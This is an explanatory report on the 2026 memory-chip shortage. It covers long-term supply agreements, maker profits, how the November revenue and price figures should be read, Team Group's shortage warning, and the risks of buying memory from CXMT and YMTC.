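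So each maker still had some 2027 output left to sell, and SK hynix planned to adjust how it used its uncommitted capacity as the market changed. Buyers without an agreement had to compete for what was left, usually with no price cap. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) found that suppliers were still putting servers first and that high costs were pushing buyers toward modules with less memory.

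Extra orders from customers with agreements can quickly shrink the supply left for other buyers. If a maker has promised 70 of every 100 chips and those customers take 10% more, the other buyers get 23 chips instead of 30, a cut of almost a quarter. Something similar happened in the third quarter, when North American cloud providers ordered more server modules after they had finished negotiating their agreements, according to TrendForce findings reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026).

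The ceilings also create a price gap between buyers who have them and buyers who don't. TrendForce estimated that they applied to about half of the memory bought, and expected them to slow the average price rise in the fourth quarter. If half the market has reached its ceiling and pays no more, a 10% rise in the average means a rise of roughly 20% for everyone else, assuming both groups started at the same price.

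### Profits and new factories

Samsung's operating profit for the third quarter was 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion). Its chip division earned 106.5 trillion of that, on sales of 147.1 trillion. The division also designs processors and makes chips for other companies, but analysts believe those businesses lost money, so memory probably earned more than the division's total. Samsung's phone and network business, which has to buy memory, made an operating loss.

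SK hynix had a quarterly operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on sales of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%. The profit was more than ten times what the company lost in all of 2023. Micron's revenue for the quarter that ended on September 3 was $54.2 billion, with a gross margin of 87%.

The makers are putting part of these profits into new capacity. Micron expected to spend about $27 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, up from the $20 billion it had planned in December, and another $25 billion in the following six months. Samsung planned to invest 76.8 trillion won in its chip division during 2026. In June SK hynix announced plans to spend 1,100 trillion won, then about $710 billion, at three South Korean sites. The spending stretches over decades, although the company brought the timetable for its Yongin site forward by 12 years (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

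Little of this will produce chips before the middle of 2027. The earliest addition is SK hynix's M15X fab in Cheongju, which the company expected to reach full capacity at the end of 2026. Micron bought an existing fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, and expects substantial shipments from it in mid-2027. Its first new Idaho fab is due to start production at about the same time, and the second in late 2028. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expects the industry's new fabs to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports his warning that memory booms have always ended once the new supply arrived.

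### The charge of deliberate scarcity

Some critics think the makers are trying to prevent the next slump. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) make this case in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, written for Gamers Nexus, a PC hardware review outlet. In earlier cycles, shoppers who paid too much in a boom could at least expect bargains in the slump. Now the makers are committing 50–70% of their output to between 5 and 16 large customers for three to five years. Burke and colleagues argue that this could eliminate the slump by keeping supplies to everyone else just tight enough to hold prices at their current level for years.

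The makers say they want a steadier business. Samsung told investors that it hoped more long-term orders would "significantly enhance the stability and visibility of our business", and that it would keep enough capacity for customers without multi-year contracts. SK hynix argued in July that a glut was unlikely because it was expanding to meet confirmed demand (박 and 권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망*). Micron said the agreements gave it more confidence to invest, and blamed the shortage on obstacles to expanding production.

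The industry's past gives critics some reason for suspicion. Between 2004 and 2006, Samsung, Hynix (now SK hynix), Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices and agreed to pay more than $700 million in fines. Those companies had secretly coordinated with their rivals, whereas a long-term agreement is a contract between a maker and its customer. Similar terms at three makers do not prove that they coordinated.

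The makers show little sign of holding back chips they could sell now. Samsung expected to ship 15–20% more DRAM bits in the fourth quarter than in the third, and with margins this high, every idle wafer would be expensive. The charge is more plausible for the years after 2027. SK hynix will put up the buildings at Yongin and at another new fab, M17, ahead of schedule, but it plans to open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. Micron promised investors that it would stay "disciplined". This may be ordinary caution after the losses of 2023, but it would still leave fewer surplus chips for shoppers in a slump.

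A sharp fall in AI spending could still make the plan fail. The price floors protect only the output under contract, so the makers would have to sell the rest at the market price. They would also have to hold their largest customers to their commitments, and at Micron deposits cover only about a fifth of those commitments.

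## What the November price figures measure

The price of DRAM roughly quadrupled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The 369% figure that spread in November measures growth in DRAM makers' revenue. Counterpoint Research published it on November 5, and Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) accurately reported the next day that revenue had risen almost fivefold, to nearly $200 billion from July to September.

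TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, published on November 11, put the 369% figure in a headline about memory prices. The article correctly describes the figure as revenue growth, but anyone who saw only the headline would have taken it for a price rise.

### Revenue, volume and price

Revenue is the price per bit multiplied by the number of bits sold, so revenue and price grow at the same rate only if the number of bits stays the same. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, Samsung's average DRAM price rose about 40% and its bit shipments grew by a low single-digit percentage, according to TrendForce. Together these raised its DRAM revenue by 43%.

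A fast-growing company's revenue growth can differ greatly from the rise in its prices. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 613% higher than a year earlier (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). The company attributed this to larger sales volumes as well as higher prices.

Counterpoint also reported that DRAM bit shipments rose about 4%, and several news reports set this figure beside the 369% revenue growth without giving a period for it. Growth of 369% means that revenue was 4.69 times as high as before, so if both figures covered a year, the price per bit would have risen 351% (4.69 ÷ 1.04 = 4.51).

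But the 4% is growth over the previous quarter. 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) describes it with the standard Chinese term for quarter-on-quarter change, and Le Monde Informatique also reports that volumes rose about 4% over the quarter. The 351% therefore combines a year of revenue growth with three months of volume growth, so it is almost certainly too high.

TrendForce found that DRAM revenue grew 24.5% from the second quarter to the third. Dividing 1.245 by 1.04 to remove the 4% increase gives an estimated price rise of about 20% for the quarter, the same as Samsung reported for its own DRAM.

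The full-year answer depends on how many more bits the makers sold than in the third quarter of 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026) projected in January that DRAM production would grow 24% during 2026, and Micron had expected the industry to ship about 20% more. Growth of 4% a quarter would come to 17% over four quarters.

| Growth in bits over the year | Rise in price per bit | Price as a multiple of a year earlier |
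|---|---|---|
| 0% | 369% | 4.7 |
| 4% | 351% | 4.5 |
| 17% | 301% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 291% | 3.9 |
| 24% | 278% | 3.8 |

The last three rows are the most plausible, so a rise of about 300% is a reasonable estimate. It is uncertain because the 20% and 24% figures are calendar-year forecasts, not counts of what the makers shipped.

The revenue figure is more reliable. TrendForce compiles its own totals, and Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) gives $41.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025. A year later, TrendForce's total was $192.6 billion, up 365%.

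### The DRAM prices on one scale

Counterpoint put the average price of all DRAM sold in the third quarter at $1.90 per gigabit. At that price, $200 billion buys about 105 billion gigabits, or 13 billion gigabytes. Each extra cent per gigabit brings the makers about $1 billion more a quarter.

Other prices in the November reports were for single chips of different sizes, so they need converting before anyone can compare them. The table uses figures that TechRadar collected from several sources.

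| Product | Date | Reported price | Per gigabit | Per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All DRAM, average | Third quarter of 2026 | $1.90 per Gb | $1.90 | $15.20 |
| DDR5 chip, 16 Gb, contract | October 2025 | $8.70 | $0.54 | $4.35 |
| DDR5 chip, 16 Gb, contract | September 2026 | $48 | $3.00 | $24.00 |
| DDR4 chip for PCs, 8 Gb, contract | October 2026 | $27.50 | $3.44 | $27.50 |
| Server modules, 2018 peak | 2018 | About $1 per Gb | $1.00 | $8.00 |

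The DDR5 chip cost 5.5 times as much in September 2026 as eleven months earlier, a rise of about 450%. This is a true price rise, larger than the 369% rise in revenue. Average prices rose less because they also include HBM sold at prices agreed long before and memory sold under price ceilings.

The same things help explain why the $1.90 average is so far below $3.00, and so does timing. An average for July to September roughly reflects prices in mid-August, while the DDR5 price is for September. With prices rising about 20% a quarter, six weeks would add around 10%, taking $1.90 to about $2.10. The rest of the gap has to come from differences between products and between buyers.

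DDR4 cost more than DDR5, as it had a year earlier. Its price is a poor guide to what cloud providers pay for new servers, but it matters a lot to companies that still make equipment designed for DDR4.

The $1.90 figure covers every kind of DRAM, while the $1 figure from the 2018 peak covers only server modules, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that memory now costs about twice as much. The DDR5 chip is a closer match for a server module, and it costs three times as much per gigabit as the 2018 modules did. Large customers with price ceilings probably pay less than that. Adjusting for general inflation since 2018 would also narrow the gap somewhat.

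### Where a tenfold rise could come from

The largest price increase cited was nearly tenfold, a figure attributed to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* (2026), published in late November. None of the contract prices in the table rose that much in a year.

Measuring over a longer period can produce such a number. In a note of October 28, Counterpoint's MS Hwang wrote that DRAM had once cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit and now cost about $2, roughly seven to ten times as much. That starting price is well below the 54 cents per gigabit that the DDR5 chip cost in October 2025.

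The tenfold figure could also come from spot prices, since the spot price of a common DDR5 chip had already quadrupled in the autumn of 2025. A tenfold rise is therefore believable for some chips over some periods, but most buyers did not pay ten times as much in 2026 as in 2025.

### What the chips in a retail module cost

Shoppers buy finished modules, whose prices cover the memory chips, the circuit board, assembly, testing, shipping, and the margins of the module maker and the shop. The chips are now by far the largest part of the cost.

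A 32 GB DDR5 module with no error correction needs sixteen 16 Gb chips. At contract prices, those chips cost $139 in October 2025 and $768 in September 2026. The $139 figure fits well with the $149 Samsung was charging for a complete 32 GB module in September 2025. The chips for a 16 GB DDR5 module rose from about $70 to $384 over the same period. A 16 GB DDR4 module needs sixteen 8 Gb chips, which together cost $440 at the October 2026 price.

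These sums are rough estimates of what it costs to replace a module on the shelf. A shop that bought its stock months ago can sell it for less than that and still make a profit, so retail prices tend to lag contract prices. Module makers that buy chips on the spot market may have quite different costs.

Retail prices should rise by a smaller percentage than chip prices, because the other costs have not gone up nearly as much. If everything besides the chips adds $30 to the price of a 32 GB module, a 5.5-fold rise in the cost of the chips would raise the total 4.7-fold, from $169 to $798. Both increases are $629. So a percentage from a shop and a percentage from a contract price survey can differ even when both are right.

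### NAND prices and the effect of the product mix

NAND revenue grew even faster than DRAM revenue. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that NAND revenue rose around 400% over the year to the third quarter, while bit shipments grew 14%. Revenue was therefore about five times as high, and the average price per bit was about 4.4 times as high (5 ÷ 1.14), a rise of roughly 340%. Over the latest quarter, bit shipments grew 6% and the average price rose about 16%.

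Part of that increase came from a shift in sales toward more expensive products. Data centers buy enterprise SSDs, which are built for heavy use and cost more per bit than the NAND in phones and memory cards. If a maker sells 60 units at $1 and 40 at $2, its average price is $1.40. If it then sells 40 at $1 and 60 at $2, the average rises 14% to $1.60, even though neither product's price has changed.

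SK hynix raised its average NAND price by a little over 20% in the quarter while selling about as many bits as before. Choi attributes the increase to a shift toward enterprise SSDs. Sandisk's share of worldwide NAND bit shipments, by contrast, rose by one percentage point, while its share of revenue fell by two.

Revenue per bit differs widely between makers. Samsung had 24% of bit shipments and 28% of revenue, while YMTC of China had 16% and 13%. On average, Samsung got about 40% more per bit than YMTC, which sells little to data centers. The 340% is a fair measure of how much more the makers earned per bit, but a phone maker buying the same NAND chip as a year earlier may have seen a smaller price rise.

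The best-known NAND benchmark, the contract price of a 128 Gb MLC (multi-level cell) chip, stopped rising in October after 21 months of increases. It was $30.61, the same as in September. MLC chips store two bits in each memory cell. Most SSDs use newer chips that store three or four, which makes them cheaper per bit.

The flat price is evidence that buyers of this older type had stopped paying more. It provides little information about enterprise SSDs, which are driving most of the revenue growth. Every major NAND maker had raised its average price by at least 10% in the previous quarter.

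### What was still rising in November

DRAM prices were still rising, though more slowly than in the spring. *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the price of the 8 Gb DDR4 chip rose 5.8% in October, its nineteenth monthly record in a row. TechRadar also cited Barclays' figures for the increase over three months, which were 24% for DDR4 and 20% for DDR5. The DDR4 figure works out at about 7.4% a month, so October's increase was probably a little below the recent pace.

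TrendForce's revenue totals show the slowdown over a longer period. Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026) and *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) give the figures for the first half of 2026.

| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Increase in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $41.4 billion | 30.9% | $9.8 billion |
| Fourth, 2025 | $53.6 billion | 29.4% | $12.2 billion |
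| First, 2026 | $97.0 billion | 81% | $43.4 billion |
| Second, 2026 | $154.7 billion | 59.5% | $57.7 billion |
| Third, 2026 | $192.6 billion | 24.5% | $37.9 billion |

In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 93–98%, more than revenue did, partly because HBM prices were largely fixed. 박 reported that TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to rise only 10–15% in the fourth quarter, and prices for all DRAM, including HBM, to rise 15–20%. TrendForce attributed the slower rise to the price ceilings in long-term agreements and to PC and phone makers struggling to pay more.

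HBM held the average price down early in the year, but by the fourth quarter TrendForce expected it to pull the average up. Someone who followed only conventional DRAM prices would therefore see a sharper slowdown than the makers saw in their overall prices.

A small percentage increase on a high price can still add a lot to a PC maker's budget for the next quarter. A 10–15% rise from $48 would add $4.80 to $7.20 to the price of the DDR5 chip, which cost only $8.70 in October 2025.

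Slower price growth also does not mean that more memory is available. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported in late October that price growth had slowed sharply while the shortage was getting worse. Industry sources told Han that they expected supply from the leading makers to fall by 30–50% for two or three quarters. This forecast may describe the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements. It can hardly describe total output, because TrendForce expected bit shipments to grow in the fourth quarter.

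Yearly comparisons will soon be misleading too, even if the market stays where it is. TrendForce's totals imply that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about 389% higher than a year earlier, so growth had already been above the 369% that later made headlines. If DRAM revenue stayed at $192.6 billion a quarter, yearly growth would fall to 259% in the fourth quarter of 2026, 99% in the first quarter of 2027 and 24% in the second. Headlines could then report a collapse in growth while buyers were still paying just as much.

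## Team Group's warning of 2 November

Team Group, the Taiwanese module maker, has to buy its chips at these prices. On November 2 its chief executive, Gerry Chen (Chen Ching-wen), told investors on the third-quarter earnings call that the shortage was about to get worse. Herbst reported that Chen expected the worst of it to last until the end of June 2027. He saw "no downward price trend whatsoever" in 2027 and did not expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. He warned that buyers could reach a point where "even money can't buy goods".

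Accounts of the call differ on when the worst of the shortage will end. Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point* reports that the shortage will worsen until the end of 2027. Herbst, TechSpot's *TeamGroup warns the memory shortage has not reached its peak yet* (2026) and Han's *Team Group expands capacity 50% for AI and industrial control* (2026) all put the end of the worst period in the second quarter of 2027. Mid-2027 is the safer reading. TrendForce had also expected the worst shortage in the first half of 2027, according to 三立新聞網's *記憶體每股配8.6元的它 8月17日除息*, a Taiwanese news report from August. On Chen's forecast, buyers would then face at least another year of less severe shortage.

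### Contracts that deliver too little

Team Group has signed supply agreements with chipmakers for about 30 years, but those agreements no longer cover all the chips it needs. "We have contracts but can't get enough volume," Chen said. The company buys the rest on the spot market, where he put prices at 30% to 50% above contract prices. For the 16 Gb DDR5 chip, which had a contract price of $48 in September, that would mean a spot price of $62 to $72.

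Suppose a module maker gets 60% of its chips under contract and buys the other 40% at a premium of 40%. If the contract price is 100, its average cost is:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 140 = 116

It pays 16% more than a rival whose contracts cover everything. At a contract price of $48 a chip, the sixteen chips in a 32 GB module would cost the rival $768 and the less-covered buyer about $891. The table gives the extra cost for other combinations.

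| Share of needs met under contract | Spot premium of 30% | Spot premium of 40% | Spot premium of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| 60% | 12% | 16% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 24% | 30% |

A buyer's costs can therefore rise even when contract and spot prices both stay the same. Suppose the contract price is 100 and the spot price is 40% higher. If suppliers cut the buyer's allocation from 80% of its needs to 40%, its average cost rises about 15%, from 108 to 124. Surveys of contract prices would not pick up this increase. In practice the spot premium would probably widen too, because other buyers with smaller allocations would also be looking for chips on the spot market.

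### Rationing by quantity

Contract prices are fixed between negotiations, so they cannot rise during a shortage until enough buyers drop out, as prices would in a simple market. The maker therefore rations its chips by allocating a limited quantity to each buyer, and a buyer willing to pay the contract price may not get all the chips it wants. The spot premium is evidence that some buyers would pay much more than the contract price.

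A maker might have 100 chips to sell when server customers want 75 and other customers want 50. If it treated everyone equally, each customer would get 80% of its order. If it filled the server orders first, the other customers would get only half of theirs. The contract price and the maker's output are the same in both cases. Makers have reasons to ration this way instead of selling every chip to the highest bidder. They want their largest customers to keep buying in the next slump, and long-term agreements commit much of their output in advance.

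Whether a buyer can get memory by paying more depends partly on the seller. Some buyers, including Team Group, already cannot get more chips from a memory maker at the contract price. Customers whom some makers cut off in late 2025 could still buy modules at a higher price, and Team Group was still finding chips on the spot market in November 2026. Chen's warning that buyers would find nothing to buy was a forecast, and Tom's Hardware reported it as a risk for "some purchasers".

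A company can usually get a few hundred chips by outbidding another buyer, but it may be unable to get 100,000 of a particular type by a fixed date, especially if it cannot redesign its product to use another type. Production can also stop when chips are available but cost so much that the company would have to charge more for its product than customers will pay.

The largest buyers are better protected. Cloud providers with long-term agreements have reserved output years ahead, but even they cannot get all the HBM they want. Apple also warned of soaring memory costs around the time of Team Group's call (Lilly, 2026, *Apple And Team Group Reveal When The Memory Crisis Will Hit Peak*).

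The chairman of Acer, a large Taiwanese PC maker, disputed that there was a general shortage. He said on September 19 that supplies of DDR4 and DDR5 had increased, that DDR4 was in surplus, and that only certain products, such as some high-end memory, were still in short supply. Chinese makers were adding capacity, and suppliers' quotes varied widely, according to Up Media's *記憶體真的缺貨？* (2026). He thought Acer's memory costs might fall in 2027. Acer negotiates with memory suppliers, so it gains if they believe prices have peaked. The 5.8% rise in the DDR4 contract price in October also makes a surplus seem unlikely. But his comments suggest that a big PC maker could still get ordinary memory. In 三立新聞網's *宏碁陳俊聖吐「記憶體沒很缺」！專家警告1事*, the financial commentator 葉育碩 said that some types of DDR5 were still scarce, but that it was too simple to say all memory was.

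Zyxel, a much smaller Taiwanese maker of networking equipment, was still getting parts but reported longer waits for them and higher memory costs. Its revenue fell 11.4% from the second quarter to the third, partly because telephone companies were spending less (Jing, 2026, *AI squeezes chip component capacity as Zyxel flags longer lead times*).

Chen's warning is therefore most believable for smaller companies that need large quantities of a specific chip and have no guaranteed supply from a maker. Little evidence suggests that it applies to cloud providers or the biggest device makers.

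### What Team Group gains from the shortage

Team Group struggled to buy chips in the third quarter, but its revenue rose almost 34% from the second quarter to a record NT$10.14 billion (about $312 million). Net profit rose nearly 50% to NT$3.62 billion, and gross margin rose from 42.8% to 49.3%.

In a boom, much of a module maker's profit comes from chips rising in price while it holds them. If it buys a chip for $40 and sells it a few months later in a module priced as if the chip cost $48, it makes $8 on top of its usual margin. Once the price levels off at $48, the maker pays $48 for its next batch and the extra profit disappears, even though chips are still expensive.

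Chen therefore has an interest in predicting further increases. Customers who believe him will order sooner and accept higher prices, and investors will value the company's chip inventory more highly. But he also deals directly with the memory makers and knows how much of each order they fill, which few outsiders know. His account of short deliveries and the spot premium describes the company's own purchases, so it deserves more weight than his forecast for 2028, which depends on other companies' factories and on AI spending.

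The results don't yet show that Team Group was running out of chips. Its gross margins imply that the cost of the goods it sold rose about 19%, while revenue rose 34%. Either it passed on more than the full cost of its spot purchases, or it was still selling chips it had bought earlier for less. The average price of DRAM rose about 20% over the same quarter. If Team Group's prices rose by the same amount, it sold around 12% more memory than in the second quarter, although a shift toward expensive server products could account for some of that increase.

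Over a longer period, Team Group probably sold less memory. Its revenue from January to August was 87% higher than a year earlier, according to the Liberty Times' *記憶體漲價趨勢不會停 十銓：這次真的不一樣* (2026). DRAM makers' revenue was up about 389% in the second quarter. If, for illustration, Team Group's average price had tripled, it would have sold about 38% less memory. Weaker consumer demand could have reduced sales as much as short supply did.

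Most of the cut seems to have been in sales to consumers. Herbst and TechSpot reported that business customers brought in 64.6% of Team Group's revenue from January to September 2026, up from 24.6% in the same months of 2025, while the consumer share fell from about 75% to 35%. Total revenue nearly doubled, so revenue from consumers was probably flat or slightly down, and the amount of memory sold to them was probably well down. Chen said the change came from customer demand and was not a strategic choice.

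Team Group has also bought a site of about 3,300 square meters in New Taipei City. It expects the site to open in the second quarter of 2027 and raise its production capacity by roughly 50%. The site will turn chips into finished products, so it will not relieve the chip shortage and may increase competition for chips. The investment suggests that the company expects to get enough chips to use the extra capacity, even though the site is due to open during the period when Chen says chips may be unavailable at any price.

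### Its earlier forecasts

In early August, Team Group expected the DRAM shortage to last through 2027, according to *Team Group 2Q26 profit surges more than 200-fold* (Han, 2026). By November, Chen expected the market to balance no earlier than mid-2028. It is too soon to test either forecast.

His shorter-term predictions have done fairly well. On September 11, he said that memory prices would keep rising and that "this time is really different". DRAM prices rose again in October, and TrendForce expected further increases in the fourth quarter, but the benchmark NAND price stopped rising in October. The forecast was also fairly easy to make, since DRAM prices had been rising for more than a year, and the company has yet to show that it can predict a turning point.

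### Other module makers

Transcend, another Taiwanese maker of modules and storage products, said in August that the shortage could last through 2027 and that its suppliers had warned of even tighter supplies that year than in 2026. It expected prices to keep rising for a long time (Han, 2026, *Transcend warns memory shortage could extend through 2027*). But by November its chairman, 束崇萬, expected prices to stay high but flat in the short term (DIGITIMES, *記憶體價格高原期？*).

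Transcend's third-quarter profit fell 40% from the previous quarter as shipments dropped and it paid more for chips, although its profit for the first nine months was still a record, as Han reported in *Transcend Information's 3Q26 profit falls 40%, 9M hits record* (2026). Shipments may have dropped because Transcend was short of chips, because the prices put off its customers, or both.

Transcend's forecast carries some weight because it goes against the company's interest. A module maker with stock to sell benefits when customers expect prices to rise. Transcend expects prices to level off, which is compatible with Chen's prediction that they will not fall, but the two companies disagree about whether prices will rise much further.

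Profits at several of China's largest module makers also fell sharply from the second quarter to the third. Chinese module makers' profits for the first nine months were still far higher than a year earlier, by more than 300-fold in one case. *China's memory module bellwethers post record profits as 3Q26 momentum fades* (Hsiao, 2026) links the quarterly decline to shrinking gains from inventory bought cheaply before prices rose. Team Group's margin was still growing, perhaps because it had more of this inventory left or because of its move toward business customers.

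Adata, a larger Taiwanese rival, has been the most bullish. In July its chairman, Chen Li-bai, told the *Commercial Times* that there was no sufficient basis for talk of supply loosening. He suggested waiting until after 2030 to discuss whether an AI bubble would come in 2040 or 2050. Lilly (2026), in *Adata Chairman Warns Memory Crisis Is Way Worse Than You Think*, reported his reasons, which were that new uses for AI would keep demand growing and that Samsung and SK hynix would be careful not to build too much capacity. The second reason is easier to check, and it is supported for now by the makers' plans to install machines only as demand requires.

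Chen's prediction that prices will not fall in 2027 looks weakest for NAND. *NAND price rally enters plateau as supply stays tight* (Han, 2026) cited supply-chain sources in July who said that prices had levelled off at a high level and that expensive chips were discouraging trade on the spot market. By early November, suppliers said there was still demand but prices could no longer rise, and Kioxia had become more cautious about the next quarter. *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (Han, 2026) called this a turning point after about 18 months of increases. If DRAM prices level off too, Team Group's margins could shrink as Transcend's did, even if chips remain as hard to get as Chen expects.

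## The risks of buying Chinese memory chips: the CSIS report of 19 November

Companies that cannot get enough memory from the three large makers may be able to buy it from two Chinese companies, CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes NAND. On November 19, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, a report by Lauryn Williams on the risks of buying Chinese memory chips. Williams (2026) writes that US companies that need conventional DRAM have to weigh short-term needs against longer-term considerations. CSIS also organized a discussion, *Understanding the Memory Chip Crunch & the Way Ahead*, on the causes of the shortage and possible responses.

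Critics of Chinese memory chips worry that the chips might contain hidden functions, that US companies might come to depend on a rival state, that subsidized competition might ruin chipmakers in allied countries, and that buyers might run into legal trouble. The evidence for these worries varies a lot.

### CXMT and YMTC

The engineer Zhu Yiming and the city government of Hefei started CXMT in 2016. The company licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a failed German memory chip maker, and hired engineers with experience abroad. According to *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Hefei's investment funds paid about 80% of the cost of the first phase and kept paying for nearly a decade. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, by which time its accumulated losses came to 36.65 billion yuan (more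 than $5 billion).

The shortage then sharply improved CXMT's finances. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.8 billion, and 박 reported a gross margin of 89.5%, close to Micron's. According to Counterpoint Research (2026), the company listed its shares in Shanghai in July and raised about $8.55 billion. Counterpoint expects CXMT to double its capacity by 2030.

SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will end 2026 with almost as much wafer capacity as Micron, having added more during the year than any of the big three.

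| Maker | DRAM wafers a month, end of 2026 | Added during 2026 | To be added in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720,000 | 15,000 | 50,000 |
| SK hynix | 595,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Micron | 385,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| CXMT | 350,000 | 85,000 | 70,000 |

Wafer counts overstate CXMT's share of DRAM output. SemiAnalysis expects the company to have about 17% of the world's DRAM capacity at the end of 2027 but to ship only 12% of the bits that year. On those figures, a CXMT wafer yields about two-thirds as many bits as the average wafer elsewhere. The gap may be a little smaller, since some of the new capacity will open late in the year.

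CXMT gets fewer bits from a wafer partly because its process technology is older. *Should the US Buy from CXMT?*, an essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, puts CXMT at least three generations behind the big three. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project the finest circuit patterns, and export controls keep CXMT from buying them. A US rule also requires a license to send American equipment to factories that make advanced chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT spends over 30% more than its rivals to produce a bit of DDR5.

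The lag is worst in HBM. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have 97% of the world's HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. SemiAnalysis estimates CXMT's HBM3 yield at about 35% for making the chips and 70% for stacking them, so only about a quarter of its potential output is usable. CXMT is closer to the leaders in phone memory. *China’s CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* (Park, 2026) reports that it is supplying a new generation of low-power DRAM for a Xiaomi folding phone.

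YMTC holds a larger share of its market, NAND flash. It had 13% of world shipments in the third quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint figures cited in NewMaxx's *YMTC rockets to 13% shipment share in NAND Flash* (2026), and 16% a year later. NewMaxx also cites a TechInsights estimate that YMTC's prices were 10–20% below its foreign rivals'. In August 2026 the company completed a review that Chinese firms must pass before listing their shares, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026). *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), on the blog Borecraft, describes YMTC as also moving into DRAM.

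### The case for buying

By February 2026, HP and Dell were testing whether CXMT's DRAM met their requirements. HP planned to use the chips only in products sold outside the United States, according to sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Leading PC manufacturers considering using Chinese memory chips*. In May, The Wire China's *Amid a Global Memory Chip Supply Crunch, Is China the Answer?* (2026) reported that Ray Wang of SemiAnalysis still expected US companies to be "hesitant" because of the politics, but saw growing interest.

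Apple has made the most public case for buying Chinese memory chips. Williams explains it in an earlier CSIS article, *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Apple argues that the chips could relieve makers of non-sensitive consumer electronics until new factories open elsewhere. One proposal would limit the chips to products sold in China. If a company sold a fifth of its phones there, for example, it could use CXMT memory in those phones and put all its Samsung, SK hynix and Micron chips in the rest. American users' phones would then contain no Chinese memory.

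ChinaTalk supports that arrangement but doubts that Apple would get many chips. Xiaomi, Lenovo, Alibaba Cloud and other Chinese customers already take all of CXMT's output. ChinaTalk thinks the main benefit is bargaining power, because a buyer with a qualified alternative can press Samsung for a lower price. That bargaining power is weak in the present market, because Samsung loses little if one customer leaves while others want more chips than it can make.

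Samsung, SK hynix and Micron oppose letting Chinese makers into the market and have warned that government intervention could "distort" it. They also profit from having fewer competitors. Williams endorses neither side, but reports that experts want much more analysis of the costs and benefits, including the effect on US competition with China.

### Hidden functions

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, warns that compromised chips could give China lasting access to a computer, or leak its data, in ways that are hard to detect. DRAM is a poor tool for this because a DRAM chip runs no software and has no network connection, so it has no obvious way to send anything to an outsider. It stores or returns data in response to commands from the processor, and JEDEC, the industry's standards body, lists those commands for DDR5 in a published specification.

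A public standard does not rule out tampering, however, because it specifies how a chip behaves at its connections and leaves the internal circuits to the maker. Ordinary tests could miss a hidden circuit that stayed idle until a particular pattern of data arrived, then corrupted the memory or crashed the machine. Such a circuit might also help an attacker who could already run a program on the computer. Researchers showed in 2015 that a program could take control of a machine by flipping a few bits in ordinary DRAM, a weakness known as Rowhammer.

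But CXMT would have to build the circuit into chips without knowing which machines most of them would go into. Many of those machines would belong to Chinese companies. If the circuit were discovered even once, CXMT could lose its foreign sales. Many server processors can also encrypt what they write to memory, which makes stored data much harder to exploit.

SSDs deserve more caution because an SSD's controller runs software that handles every file on the drive, and the maker can change that software through updates. A buyer can avoid much of the danger by combining YMTC's NAND chips with a controller from a trusted supplier and encrypting data before it reaches the drive.

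Tampering is the weakest reason to refuse CXMT's DRAM for phones and laptops. Sabotage could do much more harm in a weapons system or a power grid, where even a remote chance of it may justify paying more for another maker's chips.

### Dependence on China

In *The True Cost of Cheap Chips*, Akhter (2026) argues against even the China-only plan, because a chip that works perfectly can still give the Chinese government leverage over the company that needs it. Akhter, a Microsoft attorney writing in a personal capacity, points out that Apple has already made concessions in China, such as moving Chinese users' iCloud data to a state-owned operator in 2018. Buying memory from CXMT would add another source of pressure while Apple is trying to move some manufacturing to India and Vietnam.

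The example also shows how much leverage China already has over Apple through Chinese factories and customers. Using CXMT memory only in phones sold in China would add fairly little to that leverage, but a company that used it in products sold worldwide would be taking a bigger risk.

Standard chips should be easier to replace than most parts. A DDR5 module from Micron fits the same slot as one with CXMT chips. However, phone makers have to test soldered memory in each design, and CSIS notes that carmakers need a long time to qualify any new part. In a shortage, the other makers also have no chips to spare. If China stopped exports to a US company in 2027, that company would have to look for replacements in the market that Team Group describes.

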